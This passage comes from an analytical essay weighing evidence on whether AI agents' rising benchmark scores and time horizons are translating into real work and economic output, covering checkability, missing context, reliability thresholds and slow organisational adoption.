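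A shortfall from a trend reflects everything that has changed since the trend was measured. Higher interest rates, a correction after pandemic overhiring, and work moving abroad could each have reduced white-collar hiring. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that employment would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

The timing doesn't fit agents very well either, because the decline began in the spring of 2023, almost two years before Claude Code and Codex existed. Chatbots were already available, so AI more broadly could have contributed from the start, and agents could have added to the decline later. A national total can't separate these possibilities; that would require comparing firms or occupations that had been hiring at similar rates and then differed in how much they used AI.

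Slow hiring is also ambiguous. A company may leave a position empty because an agent now does the work, because managers expect one to do it soon, or because sales are poor. AI has replaced work only in the first case, and even then the number of jobs doesn't show what happened to output. A firm with fewer analysts has become more productive if it still produces the same reports, but may not have if it now produces fewer.

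## The arguments over whether benchmark gains carry over to work

Agents' benchmark scores have risen far more than any measured gain in output. Sceptics blame weaknesses that benchmarks hide. Agents may be good mainly at work that a program can grade, lack the knowledge that jobs depend on, or fail too often for anyone to rely on them. Others think agents are already capable enough but organisations are slow to use them. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If organisations are the obstacle, agents will have larger effects each year even if the models stop improving. If agents are good mainly at work that a program can grade, higher scores may change little outside programming.

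### Checkability

Developers can most easily train agents on tasks that a program can grade, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Most office work is different, and METR acknowledges that jobs tend to involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. Benchmark scores therefore overstate how well agents would do most office work.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, that AI is still much better at tasks whose results can be checked. He expects it to stay far from human creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. Naam used a similar argument to explain why agents do so much worse inside AI companies than benchmarks predict.

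Some people go further and conclude that agents are improving only at checkable tasks. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) replies in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that they confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only "a couple of years behind" on work that is harder to check.

Forecasts depend on whether agents are only behind at a skill or are also improving at it more slowly. Suppose agents can finish 64-hour programming tasks but only one-hour negotiating tasks. If both lengths double every four months, agents will handle 64-hour negotiations in two years. If the negotiating length doubles every eight months while the programming length still doubles every four, that will take four years, and the gap between the two skills will have grown from 64-fold to 4,096-fold. Today's scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires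 repeated measurements.

Todd's evidence is a long list of such measurements. One benchmark, LMCA, comes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and contains more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. It compares models' scores for the quality of each argument with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028. Another benchmark measures "research taste" by having a model design experiments to improve an AI system. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same performance.

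Both benchmarks measure judgement by giving it a checkable target. In LMCA the target is to match an expert's number, and in the test of research taste it is to reduce an amount of computing power. A researcher choosing what to work on for the next three years has no such target. Any benchmark of hard-to-check work has this limit, because it has to leave out the parts that nobody can grade.

Todd also cites Harvey's benchmark of legal work, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. He takes the two figures from separate leaderboards, the earlier one labelled version 1, so a change in the test may account for part of the rise. Earlier models may also have been making progress that the scores didn't show. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes having 12 models from a three-year period try to reproduce the same piece of research.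 The ability seemed to appear suddenly, but finer measurement showed steady improvement years earlier. That is only one task, but the same could easily happen on a legal benchmark that gives no credit for partly finished work.

Book sales are weaker evidence. According to Todd, about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and they earn about 10% of revenue. On average, then, each earns about 44% as much as a book with less AI text or none. These sales show that people will buy such books, but a person may have written most of the text, and sales also depend on price and marketing. Todd also quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026 but said four months later that agents were doing weeks or months of expert financial work in hours or days. A demanding employer's change of mind is some evidence, but the developers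 in METR's trial also believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

The best support for Todd's view comes from tests with human judges. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and METR's researchers rated newer models higher than older ones at designing evaluations. Agents are therefore improving at some work that no program can grade. Neither result shows that hard-to-check work in general lags by two years, and Todd himself says that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

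He expects progress to continue because checkability is a matter of degree. He argues that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to others. His argument is more convincing for some kinds of work than for others. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to putting all hard-to-check work in one category, and a reader's comment on it predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. For example, a developer can pay lawyers to grade thousands of contracts, but paying more graders helps much less if they disagree about what a good result is.

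### Context

An agent that solves a benchmark task might fail at the same task as part of a job. Benchmark tasks usually come with everything the agent needs in writing, and their aims stay fixed. A longtime employee knows things that nobody has written down, and adjusts when a manager's aims change.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* applies this argument to time horizons. METR's horizons reflect the speed of newcomers to a project, not of its maintainers, who are much faster. The critique concludes that METR measures the wrong thing, because most programmers know the software they work on.

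That goes too far, because companies pay contractors and new employees for real work, and a measure based on newcomers can still show how fast agents are improving.

The usual reply is that companies can give agents the missing knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, explained why this helps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compared what a model learned in training to a person's hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text the model is given to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better when it is given the relevant chapter. Similarly, an agent can use a project's design documents and past reviews if someone supplies them.

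Karpathy also pointed out that one can't simply tell an agent something and expect it to remember. Giving the agent notes to read before each task can partly make up for this. Cotra expects agents to be good at keeping such notes, because they are cheap and far more patient than people. Agents could document every decision on a project, which few human teams bother to do.

However, she doubts that written records can replace an understanding of the whole project. People do better work when they know what their colleagues are trying to achieve, and much of that never gets into a list of tasks. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without this understanding to finish it might itself take two months.

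Complete instructions make a large difference. Cotra notes that by March 2026 agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Each would have taken a person weeks or months. She thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such extremely well-specified work, when the best horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours. Someone converting a game can check every question about how it should behave against the old version, but few jobs come with such a complete reference. The 100-hour figure is also much less certain than METR's, because people tend to publicise the projects that succeed.

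On GDPval and SWE-bench Pro, agents did worse when researchers cut the instructions. This supports both the sceptics' point that agents rely heavily on written context and the reply that giving them more of it works. Changing aims are a harder problem, because managers can't write down what they haven't decided yet. The agent would have to notice that something was undecided and ask. A good test would give the same agent real tasks from a company, with and without several months of accumulated notes, and compare both results with the work of experienced employees.

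### Reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate used in METR's best-known chart. The chart caused alarm in May 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model could do about half of even the longest tasks. Marcus replied that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI all along. An employer needs work that is right nearly every time, so an increase in the length of tasks that agents complete half the time doesn't show that agents are ready for employment.

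His complaint is partly about how people read the chart, and METR (2026) had itself warned against such misreadings in its January note.

A reader's comment under Marcus's essay gives a good reply, that 50% can be enough for a researcher who checks the results but would be a disaster if the work went straight to customers. The success rate that a user needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand and I minutes to explain to an agent, and nobody reviews the result. If each failure costs C minutes in total, including the time to do the task properly, delegation saves time on average when the agent's success rate p satisfies

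p > 1 − (T − I) / C

For an hour-long task that takes five minutes to explain, the required rate varies enormously:

| Consequence of a failure | Total cost | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices at once and does the task by hand | 1 hour | 8% |
| Somebody spends a working day putting things right | 8 hours | 89% |
| The company spends weeks on the consequences | 100 hours | 99.1% |

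Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers in safety-critical fields already set targets for the probability of a catastrophic failure based on its consequences. Narayanan thinks that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and doing work where mistakes have very serious consequences.

Agents don't take over every task shorter than their time horizon. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, an Epoch AI article written when the best horizons were about an hour, argues that we should expect people to still do some much shorter tasks themselves, because horizons vary so much with the kind of work and the success rate required.

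Requiring a higher success rate shortens an agent's time horizon but doesn't necessarily slow the horizon's growth. Marcus himself says that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% one. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap that roughly nine months of progress would close if horizons double every 3.6 months. Nobody has a comparable figure for 99%, and Marcus is right that the trend there could be different, since agents' reliability has risen more slowly than their accuracy.

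Marcus also predicted that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5, a later model from the same company, scored 15.8% in July, so he was probably right about Mythos. He concluded that the number of jobs AI could replace entirely would stay small, "at least for now". Scores on the index stayed low only until November.

### Adoption

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, explain the modest economic effects differently. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that a new technology raises output only after companies build products around it, people learn to use those products, and organisations change how they work. With earlier technologies the last stage took decades, and Narayanan says it has hardly begun for AI, even in software. On this account, economic effects would be weak today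 even if agents were very capable.

His main example is electricity. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced that engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around an assembly line. This change took about 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

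Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work in software. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering a product to users that someone can take responsibility for, and he thinks agents have sped up neither. He concludes that AI will transform the economy over a couple of decades even without better models, because most of the remaining obstacles are in the organisations that use it.

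*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption can be slow and that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The comparison with electricity may also be too pessimistic about speed, because an agent can write some of the software needed to connect it to a company's systems, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Individual programmers have also changed their working methods within weeks.

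A more basic difficulty is that slow adoption could excuse any disappointing result. If weak effects in 2026 don't count against agents, weak effects in 2036 might not either. Some findings would count against agents sooner. New companies have no old routines to replace, so slow adoption would be a poor explanation if those built around agents from the start produced no more per person than their competitors. It would be an equally poor explanation if people who had learned to use agents well, and had free access to them, went back to working by hand.

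Experiments with individuals can also test agents without waiting for organisations to change. METR's first trial did this, and its result counts against the agents of early 2025, at least for experienced developers working in code they knew well. A jump in companies' output within months of a new model's release, without any reorganisation, would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, because capability must then have been the main obstacle.

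Low use can itself be evidence about capability. Narayanan suggests that people who have tried AI at work without much success may know something about its limits that AI companies don't. *Lab vs. Life*, a post about the essay on the Second Thoughts blog, argues that use also affects how quickly products improve. Its example is Waymo's driverless cars, which started honking at one another at night in a crowded parking lot, a problem that emerged only once the cars were in use. If agents need this kind of experience to become reliable, slow adoption will also slow their improvement, and it will be hard to separate slow adoption from limited capability as explanations.

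### How the verdicts on 2025 have aged

Newport was judging whether agents had changed what companies produce, in response to Altman's January forecast and similar predictions. OpenAI's Kevin Weil, for example, had said that ChatGPT would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. Newport reported that ChatGPT's agent had spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He concluded that nothing like Claude Code had appeared for other kinds of work, and that nobody knew how to build the digital employees companies had promised.

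He still looks right about the January forecast. The best evidence against him is Sarkar's study of companies that used Cursor's agent, but it covered too few companies to settle the question. His description of agents outside programming has become outdated much faster. An agent that can complete two in five of the Remote Labor Index's projects is far more capable than one that gets stuck on a menu, though it still falls short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

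Newport also quoted Marcus, who said that the language models behind these agents would never deliver what their makers promised. Marcus has since credited much of the recent progress to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. He may be right, but this makes his prediction hard to test, because agents have always combined a model with tools. For an employer, it matters only whether the combination can do the work.

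By mid-2026 Newport had revised his view. In *Why isn't AI taking our jobs*, he described small-business owners who used AI to make rough but useful programs for their own operations, and he found the effects on office work "weirder and less dire" than people had predicted. Coding agents may thus be reaching other occupations by letting people who aren't programmers write software, without a separate agent for each occupation. But in *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, Newport worried that AI would make people busier, as email did, without helping them produce more of the work that matters most.

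When Karpathy said in October 2025 that this would be "the decade of agents" and not the year, he meant agents that people would give work to as they would to an employee or an intern. He said such agents "just don't work" because they lacked intelligence, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't learn from experience. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents a day earlier, noticed that Karpathy defined agents differently. Karpathy already used Claude and Codex every day and called them extremely impressive, so he accepted that agents could do well-specified programming tasks.

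Andrej Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". This is one programmer's experience, but it suggests that Altman's June 2025 claim was about six months early for someone who wanted to hand over most of his programming.

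It is too early to tell whether Karpathy's ten-year forecast is right. He said he based it on intuition from about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail. Agents have improved at programming much faster than he expected but are still weak at learning on the job, so his forecast may prove too long for some occupations and about right for others.

Cotra's forecast covered only well-specified software tasks. In January 2026 her median guess for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she expected more than 100 hours. METR's November tests suggest a horizon of about 40 hours, which would grow to a little over 50 by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months. Her January median was too low, as she admitted, but her March guess now looks too high. The comparison is rough because her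 guesses referred to tasks like those in METR's older suite, and the November tests used new ones.
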